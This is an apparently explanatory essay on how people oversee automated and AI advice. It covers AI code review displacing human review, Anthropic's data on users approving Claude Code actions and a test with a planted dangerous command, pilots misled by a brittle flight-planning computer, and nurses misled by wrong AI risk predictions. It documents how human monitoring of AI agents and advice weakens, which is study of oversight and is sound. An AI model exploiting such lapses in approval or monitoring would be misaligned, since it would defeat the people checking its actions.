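The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company responded mainly by automating review as well. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%.

Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which reviewers wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments each month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before. With twice the load, reviewers probably read some pull requests less carefully, although a silent approval may follow a careful reading.

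Changes that still got a human review with comments had to wait longer. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from first work to the end of the process. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank in 2026, but He and colleagues found that this was because more code bypassed careful human review.

The claim that automation moves work instead of removing it is only partly right here. AI took over much of the coding, which gave reviewers more to read. The company then gave much of the reviewing to AI too, and about a third of pull requests ended up with no human review. Automation has removed some work if the code that no human reviewed works as well as the code that humans did review; otherwise it has moved that work to whoever has to repair the program later.

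### What flat revert rates show

The company's records offer some evidence on whether the unread code was any good. Developers can revert, or undo, a change that causes trouble. Reverts did not become a larger share of pull requests as AI use grew, and company-wide their share fell slightly. He and colleagues also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of proposed changes that were never merged rose from 9% to 15%.

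These figures make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely. If AI had filled the program with code that obviously didn't work, developers would have had to undo much more of it.

These revert figures are much weaker evidence about faults that take longer to find, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people were reading the code. A program can also become harder to maintain without any single change being bad enough to undo. The measure is crude too, because the researchers counted how many pull requests were reverts, not how many AI-written changes were later reverted. The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests stays flat. For a typical developer at April 2026 levels of AI use, reverts rose to 1.4 times their earlier number, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times.

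Developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and pull requests that fixed bugs rose to 2.6 times their earlier number. The increase may have come from AI helping developers clear a backlog of old bugs. To find out whether AI-written changes caused new bugs, He and colleagues looked at what developers did in the week after merging such a change. Compared with the week after other changes, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than just fixing more bugs. The researchers call this result suggestive, because they couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

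### From written code to released software

More code helps only if it becomes software that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately.

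One study measured coding activity by counting commits, the small bundles of changes developers record as they work. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone on an assigned task brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, which are finished versions for others to use.

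Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. A release needs both code and people to review the code, combine it with other work and decide when it is ready. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero means it can't at all.

A simple calculation shows the effect of such a low value. A is the amount of code and H is the human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1. If they have equal weight, output is Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The actual limit depends on the weights, but there is always a limit unless people also get more done or AI takes over more of their part.

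The bottleneck explanation fits what happened to the reviewers in He and colleagues' study, but there are other possible explanations. Each release may contain more than before, and many companies update their websites continuously without publishing numbered releases. Demirer and colleagues could not measure software that companies build for internal use. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps overall but no increase in the use of new apps during the apps' first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet.

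Their model is also a partial defence of dividing work into tasks. It can predict the disappointing number of releases because it includes the human review that automated code still needs, the kind of task a Fitts list leaves out.

### Approving, watching and interrupting

Developers who use a coding agent also have to supervise it while it works. The agent can ask for permission before each action, such as deleting a file. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, long did this by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

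Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers that replaced one request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, much like the decline Mackworth found in people watching for rare signals.

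Anthropic published these results while announcing an automated check to replace the requests, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. People protecting their employer's database might be more careful, but the drop over a session would be a problem even if they started at a much higher level.

Many users stop approving each action anyway. Anthropic examined this in an earlier study, reprinted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to Blockchain News, new users let Claude Code run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does after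 a user's message.

These users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them, much like the operator whose company installs a computer to turn the valve. The interruptions show that at least some of them are paying attention, but not that experienced users are more careful, because a user who approves every action can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt. Anthropic adds that some of the change may come from people adjusting the default settings to their taste as they get to know the product. Monitoring also works only if the user notices a mistake in time. A user who stops the agent while it is writing a clumsy function loses very little, but interrupting it after it has deleted a database doesn't restore the data.

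### The law of stretched systems

Resilience engineers have a "law of stretched systems", which holds that organisations use the gains from new technology to increase output or pace, not to create slack. A hospital that gets a faster scanner, for example, soon books more patients and is as busy as before. Resilience engineers would therefore not expect the developers in He and colleagues' study to do the same amount of work in less time, even though AI made that possible.

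The company fits this description. As output doubled, the average developer's active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. These figures may exaggerate the change, because the researchers measured working time from the records each pull request leaves, but they show no sign that people were working less.

It is a weak test, however, because the chief technology officer had asked for twice the output. A supporter of the law could reply that organisations use up their slack through such targets, but one company can't show that all organisations do this. The developers in Demirer and colleagues' study had no common target, and their recorded activity also rose a lot. But GitHub doesn't record the time developers take off after finishing early, and releases rose only modestly. The data therefore fit the law better as a claim about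 how much people do than as a claim about how much they deliver. A fairer test would follow companies that introduced AI without an output target and measure working hours directly.

The strongest evidence for the law comes from code review. Developers at this company used the time they saved to produce more code rather than to read their colleagues' code more carefully, and the typical reviewer commented on no more of it than before. That left little capacity in reserve. If the automated reviewer stopped working, the company would have three times as many pull requests as in early 2025 and only one and a half times as many people to read them.

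## An experiment with pilots and a flight-planning computer

The code reviewers in He and colleagues' study had too much to read carefully. But even someone with only one suggestion to check, and enough time, may check it badly, because seeing the suggestion can change what else they look at. Researchers in Ohio tested this in the early 1990s with airline pilots and a computer that sometimes gave poor advice.

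Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 pilots a problem common in their work, which was to reroute an aircraft that had just taken off and had a storm across its planned route. A wide detour is safe but burns fuel and makes the passengers late, while a narrow one relies on the storm staying where the forecast puts it. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

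### Three versions of one tool

Each pilot worked with a map that could show the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. A second screen compared the fuel use and arrival times of up to four routes. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of this tool.

The sketchers drew their own routes by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. Pilots in the constraints group could sketch routes or set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic group had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route at the start of each case, after searching for one with no turbulence or rain. The researchers told these pilots that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original plan or develop their own route.

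The session took three hours, about half of it training. All 30 pilots replanned the same four flights in the same order, and they thought aloud so that the researchers could follow their reasoning.

### Why the computer gave poor advice

The computer treated the weather forecast as certain. If the forecast showed a gap between two storms, the computer planned as if the gap would be there when the aircraft arrived.

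An example with invented numbers shows how this can produce the wrong answer. Suppose a route through the gap takes 100 minutes and a route around both storms takes 108. A computer that treats the forecast as certain recommends the gap. But if there is a 20% chance that the gap closes and the pilot has to turn back, losing an hour, the route through it takes 112 minutes on average, so the detour is faster as well as safer. The computer's arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the possibility that the forecast is wrong, which any experienced pilot knows about.

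The computer was a brittle adviser. When its suggestions were poor, it searched as quickly and precisely as ever, and it showed them on the map in the same way as good ones. It gave no sign that it had failed, whereas Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

*Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) lists several ways advice software becomes brittle. Its designers may fail to anticipate a situation, misjudge how the software will behave in it, or make a mistake in building the software. They may also simplify the problem on purpose because a fuller model would cost too much or take too long. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder argue in *Weasel*, a paper on software for military planners, that some brittleness is inevitable because every such model is simpler than the world. The usual safeguard, according to Smith et al., is to leave the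 final decision to a person who can use their own expertise. The flight-planning experiment tested whether that safeguard works.

### What the pilots chose

The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route, or one much like it. The sketchers never saw the computer's suggestion, so their numbers show how often pilots chose such a route on their own.

| Flight | Computer's suggestion | Sketchers | Constraints group | Automatic group |
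|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Close around the north of the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2 | North of the storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3 | East, between two severe storm cells | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4 | North of the storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Layton and colleagues included Case 3 because the computer's automatic suggestion was poor. The flight was from Cheyenne, Wyoming, to San Antonio, Texas, and thunderstorms covered a large area in between. Some reached 43,000 feet, while the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The computer suggested a route between two severe cells, which might have joined and closed the gap because summer storms in Texas can grow quickly. A route to the west was better, despite some turbulence towards the end, but the computer would recommend it only if the pilot told it to accept light turbulence and rain.

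Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, compared with one of the ten sketchers. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment".

That claim is too strong, because a difference of one pilot against four is too small to be statistically reliable. Suppose the tools made no difference, and the same five of these 20 pilots would have gone east whichever version they used. Dividing the 20 at random into two groups of ten would still put at least four of the five in the same group about 30% of the time. Layton and colleagues report significance tests for the routes pilots chose in Cases 1 and 2, but none for Case 3. They end their paper by saying that a design can "induce" 40% of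 pilots to select a poor plan, but even if the effect is real, some of those pilots might have chosen the same route without the suggestion, as one sketcher did.

The automatic group also didn't always follow the computer. Nine or ten of them accepted its advice in Cases 1 and 2, where it was good, but only four did in Case 3, where it was poor. It is reassuring that most of these pilots rejected the poor advice, but an airline would be unlikely to tolerate a safeguard that fails four times in ten when the danger is a severe thunderstorm.

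The order of the cases may also have made the automatic group less suspicious, since the computer had given them good advice twice before Case 3. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the suggestion itself, because every pilot saw the cases in the same order. In real use, though, poor advice usually comes after a long run of good advice.

### Where the computer helped

The sketchers did worse in Case 2, a flight from Oakland, California, to Joliet, Illinois. The storm to the south looked smaller on the map, but the southern route had a headwind, while the northern route had a tailwind. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketchers never opened the wind display. In the other two groups combined, 19 of the 20 pilots went north. The difference was barely statistically significant (p < 0.044).

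Sketching could also waste much more fuel than that. In Case 3, one sketcher avoided the gap by flying east around the entire storm system, which took 24% more fuel than the western route. Two others made six attempts each before settling on a route. A large area of bad weather has many possible routes through it, and a computer can search them faster than a person with a mouse.

The statistical evidence that the computer helped in Case 2 is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm in Case 3. But losing eight minutes is minor compared with the risk of flying between two severe thunderstorms, so an airline might reasonably care more about the Case 3 result.

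In Case 4, neither route was clearly better. A single storm near Dallas was drifting slowly north-east. Going south took three minutes longer and about 2% more fuel than going north, but kept the aircraft away from the storm's likely path. Pilots in all three groups disagreed about whether the extra safety was worth it. Layton and colleagues conclude that planners need to be able to work out their own alternatives even when a computer offers advice, since nobody can say objectively which of these pilots was right.

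### Why "over-reliance" explains little

Layton and colleagues used the think-aloud recordings to work out, step by step, how the tool affected each decision. "Over-reliance" on the computer is a natural explanation of Case 3, but they call such labels shallow because these don't explain what the pilots were thinking or help a designer decide what to change.

Case 1 shows the experiment's method best. The flight was from near Portland, Oregon, to the Chicago area, and all 30 pilots went north of the storm. The computer's route passed fairly close to it. Six of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes stayed further north, but 18 of the 20 who could get a route from the computer accepted its suggestion. All of these routes were reasonable.

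The sketchers kept a greater distance from the storm because they had to build their routes one leg at a time. At one navigation point, they had to decide whether to turn south towards Chicago or stay north for longer. They zoomed in on the map to decide, and saw that the southern leg ran close to the predicted edge of the storm. This made them ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One talked about what might happen "if the system moved further north".

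The pilots who took the computer's route mostly looked at the finished line on a map of the whole country. At that scale it was clear of the storm and saved fuel, so they accepted it. They knew as well as the pilots who sketched their own routes that forecasts can be wrong, but nothing in their task led them to think about that when it mattered.

Layton and colleagues had made a similar oversight. They predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they didn't notice that this applied to Case 1 and didn't expect the sketchers to choose a wider detour there. They recommend that designers work out in detail what users will look at and do in each situation, and still test the design on real users.

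Blind trust is an even less convincing explanation in Case 3. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the constraints group. Several pilots in the automatic group reached the poor decision in the same way. They looked at the computer's eastern route, then produced a western one to compare with it. They rejected the western route because the turbulence display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in its last third. With no other candidate, they returned to the eastern route without considering that the storms on either side of it might move or grow. One pilot who did this said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route.

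These pilots rejected the western route because of one defect instead of comparing the two routes as a whole, a strategy psychologists call "elimination by aspects". This strategy particularly favored the eastern route, which the computer had suggested because it had no predicted turbulence. On a turbulence display, that route was bound to look better than one with some. The danger in the eastern route was that the forecast might be wrong, and no display showed that.

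Layton and colleagues' account is more useful than the word "over-reliance" because it gives a designer something to change. A warning not to trust the computer would probably have done little for pilots who believed they were checking it. The word still partly applies, because the pilots examined their own alternative for defects but were less demanding of the computer's route, which is a kind of reliance. The researchers also developed their account after seeing the results, from a small number of think-aloud recordings, and people who think aloud don't mention everything that affects them.

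Making people do more of the work isn't a complete solution either. The sketcher who chose the eastern route also worked one leg at a time. He first turned to avoid storms forecast ahead of him. But he would pass that point so early in the flight that he should have used the current weather map, which showed no storms there. Each later step led him further east, and he never compared the finished route with a western one. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

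Layton and colleagues suggest having the computer show the best route in each direction, so the pilot has to look at the weather to choose one. They add that pilots might then consider only the routes on the screen and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all the routes shown are poor.

### Dispatchers and the timing of advice

Airline dispatchers plan flights and follow them from the ground, so route planning is a larger part of their job than of a pilot's. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 of them. The 1997 paper by Smith et al. covers 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots. The pilots are probably those from the earlier experiment, in which case only the dispatchers are new evidence. Smith et al. conclude that a suggestion that comes early in people's own thinking can affect how they understand the situation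 as well as how they compare the alternatives. When the suggestion is poor, it can strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

The question still matters in practice for dispatchers. Kwon reports in the magazine Aerospace America that some of them now plan routes with AI software that searches weather and air traffic data faster than a person can.

According to Hayes and colleagues, poor suggestions seemed to do less harm when people had explored the problem themselves before seeing the computer's answer. This suggests that showing the same advice later could be an easy remedy, though the pilots' results in Case 3 are weak evidence for it. The sketchers never received a suggestion, so comparing them with the automatic group tests the effect of getting advice, not its timing. The constraints group is a better comparison, because those pilots could study the problem for as long as they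 liked before asking the computer. Three of them chose the eastern route, compared with four in the automatic group, which is practically no difference. But some of them asked for a route almost at once, so they may not have thought much first. A proper test would give everyone the same poor suggestion and vary only when it appeared. The next section describes a 2025 experiment with nurses that examines misleading advice from a more recent kind of AI.

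### Software that criticises the user's answer

Another approach is a critiquing system, which *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes as software that waits for the user to propose a decision, then points out risks, improvements and alternatives. In Case 2, for example, such a system could have alerted a sketcher who went south to the strong winds ahead and shown that a northern route would save eight minutes.

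Members of the same Ohio State group built a critic for blood banks. Before a transfusion, a technologist has to infer from a set of test results which antibodies are in the patient's blood, because some of them attack certain donors' blood. *Computers to aid blood typing*, a news article on the project, reports that there are more than 400 unusual antibodies a patient might have and that a poor match can lead to a long illness or death.

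*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who used the critic with technologists who had no computer support. Across four cases, those with the critic made fewer wrong identifications. If the critic had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance less than five times in a million. This is much stronger statistical evidence than the pilots' experiment gave. But it shows only that criticism is better than no help, and a computer that simply gave the technologists its answer might also have been better.

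The closest thing to a direct comparison is a preliminary study with 32 certified technologists, reported in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020; first printed in 1996). The study tested two roles for the computer. In one, it completed parts of the analysis whenever the technologist asked. In the other, the technologist did the whole analysis and the computer criticised it along the way. The version that did part of the work led to 29% more errors than the version that criticised.

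In this small study, at least, technologists did better when the computer criticized their work than when it did some of the work for them. It is less certain that criticism is better than advice given first, because a technologist who asks the computer to complete a step hasn't received a full answer before starting. But the reason for the difference may be similar. Suppose the computer wrongly rules out an antibody. A technologist who asked it to do that step may never look at the test results behind it, while one who did the step by hand has already seen those results and has a reason to object if the computer's answer is different.

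A critic can also be useful when it covers only part of the subject. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, recommends critics for fields where nobody could give a computer complete knowledge. A program that models wind but not storms can't plan a safe flight, but it can still warn a pilot about a headwind.

Critics also have a competence envelope. A critic that treated forecasts as certain would have flagged the careful sketchers' routes in Case 1 as wasting fuel, and some of them might have moved closer to the storm. It would also have given no warning to a pilot who flew through the gap in Case 3, and he might have taken that as approval. A critic is also less convenient than an adviser, since the person still has to do all the work. A blood bank may accept the extra work because a mistake can kill a patient. An airline dispatcher rerouting dozens of flights around the same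 storm may not have time to plan each one by hand and then read the computer's warnings.

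## An experiment with nurses and AI predictions

The flight-planning experiment had only ten pilots in each group, and much of its argument rests on one poor suggestion. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University have since tested misleading advice on a much larger group of people assessing hospital patients. They published the study in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 and described it for general readers in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

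The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and judged how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the screen always showed the patient's personal details, vital signs and laboratory results. One set-up showed only this information. A second added an AI prediction of the likelihood of an emergency, given as a percentage. A third instead added AI annotations, which highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition, and a fourth added both.

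### What "120% worse" means

Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. The researchers' article gives the scale as starting at 1, while the university gives it as starting at 0. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to those who weren't. The researchers expressed the AI's effect as a change in concern, relative to how well participants told the two kinds of patient apart without it.

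In an invented example, participants without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 3 for other patients, a gap of four points. If the AI wrongly predicts that an emergency patient is at low risk and their concern falls from 7 to 3, they have done 100% worse, because it has fallen by the whole gap. They are now only as concerned about the emergency patient as they would normally be about a stable one. If their concern falls by 4.8 points, to 2.2, they have done 120% worse and are less concerned about the emergency patient than they would normally be about a stable one.

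Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI predictions than without them when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

The difference may partly come from the scale, so it does not necessarily show that people follow bad advice more readily than good advice. In the invented example, a rating of 7 can rise by only three points but fall by seven. Participants who already judge a patient well can improve only a little with a correct prediction but can do much worse with a wrong one.

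### Why people failed on easy cases

In the nurse study, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse, when the researchers showed them misleading AI predictions for some cases they handled easily on their own. The algorithm struggled with these cases, so a human check should have worked best there. Neither the participants nor the algorithm did better on every patient, so they seemed well placed to catch each other's mistakes.

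The information that made these cases easy was still on the screen. The prediction was a solid red bar, and Rayo says it "swept everything else away". Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, so a hospital that used only annotations would probably see less benefit and less harm than one that used predictions.

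Morey, Rayo and Woods say their further analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. They think the prediction changed how participants thought about the patient, much as a finished route on a map kept some pilots from thinking about the forecast. They don't think the participants were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the AI.

That is plausible, but ratings are weak evidence of what somebody was thinking. A participant who read the chart differently because of the prediction would give similar ratings to one who copied the prediction to finish sooner. The recordings of pilots thinking aloud were better suited to distinguishing the two. It is also reasonable to give some weight to a tool that is usually right, but the participants gave it too much weight, so their own reading of the chart hardly counted.

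### When the help and the harm balance

A tool with such bad worst cases can still look good on average. As an illustration, suppose every prediction is either correct and as good as the best in the experiment, with a gain of 60, or misleading and as bad as the worst, with a loss of 108. These figures are the midpoints of the two ranges. If p is the share of misleading predictions, the average effect is 60(1 − p) − 108p, which is positive when p is below 60/168, or about 36%.

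The AI could therefore mislead nurses about a third of their patients and still slightly improve their average performance. If it misled them about one patient in ten, the average gain would be 43%. A hospital that looked only at this average would probably buy the tool, even though for one patient in ten its nurses would do worse than if they couldn't tell an emergency from a stable patient at all.

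The average also doesn't show which patients get the misleading predictions. Two hospitals might each have 100 patients, ten of whom are heading for an emergency, and use a tool that makes ten misleading predictions. The average gain is 43% in both. In the first hospital, the errors are spread evenly, so about one of them concerns an emergency patient. In the second, all ten errors concern emergency patients, so nurses are wrongly led to believe that every patient heading for an emergency is safe.

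One way to correct for this is to count errors about gravely ill patients more heavily. If a typical misleading prediction does five times as much damage because the patient is gravely ill, the break-even point falls from 36% to 10%. If it does ten times as much, the break-even point falls to about 5%.

An algorithm's errors may well cluster in the gravest cases, because these are often unusual and it has fewer past examples to learn from. But if its designers have set it to be cautious, it will mostly make mistakes about stable patients, and each mistake will send a nurse on an unnecessary visit. A hospital can find out where the errors cluster by running the algorithm on old records and sorting its mistakes by how ill the patients turned out to be.

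### Testing people and AI together

Morey, Rayo and Woods propose a method called joint activity testing, which their laboratory has developed since 2020. Researchers measure how people and the algorithm perform together rather than testing them separately. They test with good, mediocre and poor AI performance, and report the results for each level instead of averaging them.

To test a warning tool this way, a hospital could start with old cases whose outcomes it knows. It would run the tool on them and pick some with good predictions, some with bad ones and some in between. Nurses would assess these patients with and without the tool, and the hospital would plot their performance against the quality of the predictions. If the line stays fairly level as the predictions get worse, the nurses are compensating for the tool's mistakes. A steep drop means that the nurses and the tool together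 are brittle. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls such charts "Joint Performance Graphs" and presents them as a way to quantify brittleness.

This partly solves a problem with Woods's operational definition, which gave no unit for measuring brittleness in advance. The Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory's *Concepts & Methods* adds that the method should help researchers draw conclusions about situations outside the test cases. That is harder to promise, because performance that declines gradually across the tested cases could still collapse just beyond them. The method is more convincing when the tests include the tool's worst known failures, but they can't include failures that nobody has discovered.

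The researchers accept that testing won't find everything. They warn companies against just patching each error a test reveals, because other errors will remain and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather help people recognise and recover from AI mistakes. But the nurse study offers little guidance on how to do that, since the annotations, the most obvious aid, failed.

Joint activity testing is also slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored cases, and it takes expertise to design. Its inventors acknowledge this and are building software to make it easier. Few others seem to be doing anything similar in nursing. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI that can carry out tasks with some independence, included thirteen reports, but only two evaluated nurses and AI working together live.

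### How far the nurse study reaches

The percentages from the nurse study show what happens when a prediction is good or bad. They don't measure how often hospital AI makes bad predictions, because the researchers chose cases from across the whole range of prediction quality.

Most of the participants were undergraduates, and some had little clinical training. Experienced nurses might have trusted their own judgement more. The researchers adjusted for clinical experience and write that studies have not found experience to reliably predict who recovers from AI mistakes. Still, 12 licensed nurses are too few to show that nurses with years of practice would be misled as badly as students.

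The task was also simpler than real nursing. A nurse on a ward can look at the patient, ask a colleague or come back in ten minutes, and knows that a mistake could kill somebody. The participants had only a screen, and their mistakes harmed nobody. These differences probably made the participants easier to mislead. But a nurse on a busy night shift has less time to question a prediction than a student reviewing ten cases for a course.

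Rayo says the team has high confidence in its findings because the study had 462 participants, while most of its earlier studies had only 20 to 30. With that many people, such large effects are unlikely to be due to chance. But each person judged only ten patients, so the results for the most misleading predictions probably depend on a few cases. Solving that problem would require more patients, not more students.

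### Physicians who stopped most unsafe advice

Intensive-care physicians did considerably better in a more realistic experiment, reported by Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. The researchers set up a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a team member playing a nurse. Each of 38 physicians treated six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

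The physicians examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation, which the researchers had invented. The recommendation was unsafe for two of the six patients. The physicians chose their doses again and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations. Festor and colleagues also give a figure of 92%, which includes cases where physicians asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the recommendation themselves. A senior colleague would probably have caught the error, so 92% is a fair estimate for a hospital where one is always available.

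The physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If a hospital's AI made 1,000 recommendations and 50 were unsafe, physicians would stop about 42 of the unsafe ones and 276 of the safe ones at these rates. Rejecting safe advice does no harm if the physician's own dose is just as good, but the hospital then gets less benefit from the AI.

These physicians might have done better than the nursing students for several reasons. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have made them easier to reject. The physicians were under no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tried the AI in live patient care. They had also committed to a dose before they saw the recommendation. This fits the suggestion from the flight-planning research that poor advice does less harm to people who have already explored the problem. But every physician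 chose a dose first, so the experiment can't show how much that helped.

In some other ways, the physicians behaved more like the students. They closed about the same share of the gap between their first dose and the AI's whether its advice was safe or unsafe, with no significant difference. Those who moved most towards unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion. The AI's explanations didn't seem to help much. The researchers tracked the gaze of 19 physicians, who looked at the AI screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but no more at the explanations. They didn't go back to the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. When the "nurse" argued for the AI's recommendation, two junior physicians who had meant to stop an unsafe dose changed their minds.

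### A warning system that uses nurses' own concern

Neither experiment involved patients whom a mistake could hurt, but a trial of an early-warning system called CONCERN did. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that the trial ran for a year with more than 60,000 hospital patients. Those whom CONCERN monitored had a more than 35% lower risk of death than patients who received usual care, and their average stay was more than half a day shorter. The researchers published the trial in Nature Medicine in April 2025.

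The 35% is a relative reduction. For example, if 20 of every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, it would mean seven fewer deaths, which would still be a remarkable result for software that doesn't treat patients.

CONCERN calculates a risk score every hour from how nurses keep records, including when and how often they check a patient. A nurse who is worried about a patient checks more often, sometimes before the vital signs change. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, a paper on the method behind the system, points out that other staff rarely read what nurses write in these records. The score shows the nurse's concern to physicians, who can act on it.

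This may be why CONCERN helped where the predictions in the nurse study often misled. If a nurse is worried and keeps checking a patient, the score should rise, so the system is less likely to lead her to abandon a correct judgement. But on a short-staffed ward, nurses may check patients less often because they have no time, and the scores could then fall just as the ward approaches saturation. An average over 60,000 patients can't rule this out or show what happened to the patients whose scores were wrongly low. The trial therefore doesn't contradict the nurse study, because a system can save many lives overall and still make some cases worse.

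Patients in the CONCERN group were also about 25% more likely to go to intensive care. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed a decrease in unanticipated transfers to intensive care among its aims. More transfers make sense if staff notice trouble earlier, but the warnings would be much less useful in a hospital whose intensive-care unit was already full. In a commentary on the trial for JournalFeed, Peter Liu advises hospitals to increase their intensive-care capacity before they introduce the system.

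### Averages over hundreds of experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. They measured effects in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

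People and AI together did better than either alone in tasks where people outperformed the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. When the same researchers tested the spotting of fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to ignore the AI.

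The nurse study doesn't refute the earlier pattern, even though its participants went badly wrong on cases they handled well alone. Vaccaro and colleagues compared people and AI over whole tasks, while Morey, Rayo and Woods looked at individual cases within one task. A bird expert could do better overall with an AI's help and still misidentify an easy sparrow because of its wrong suggestion. But the nurse study does show that being better than the AI on a particular case is not enough to protect people from its mistakes.

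The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted the data from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone.

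These figures don't mean that a hospital should remove either the nurse or the AI. Researchers learn which partner was better only after scoring both, and the one that is better on average may still be more dangerous in its worst cases. The analyses also pool speed, accuracy and quality, which differ greatly in importance on a ward.

Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer set of experiments people gained more from AI that explained itself. That may not help with the nurses' problem, because an explanation that simply persuades people to follow the AI more often will improve their average performance if the AI is usually right, but won't help them when it is wrong.

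The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. CONCERN works somewhat like this, because nurses notice the signs and the software adds them up and passes them on. But experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues say only controlled experiments can show whether the division itself helps.

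## Airliner cockpits and the Boeing 737 MAX

Automation in an airliner moves the controls itself, unlike the AI in the nurse study, which could mislead people but couldn't treat a patient. By the 1990s, cockpit automation could fly almost an entire route while pilots supervised it through computer screens. Earl Wiener noticed that these pilots kept asking what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

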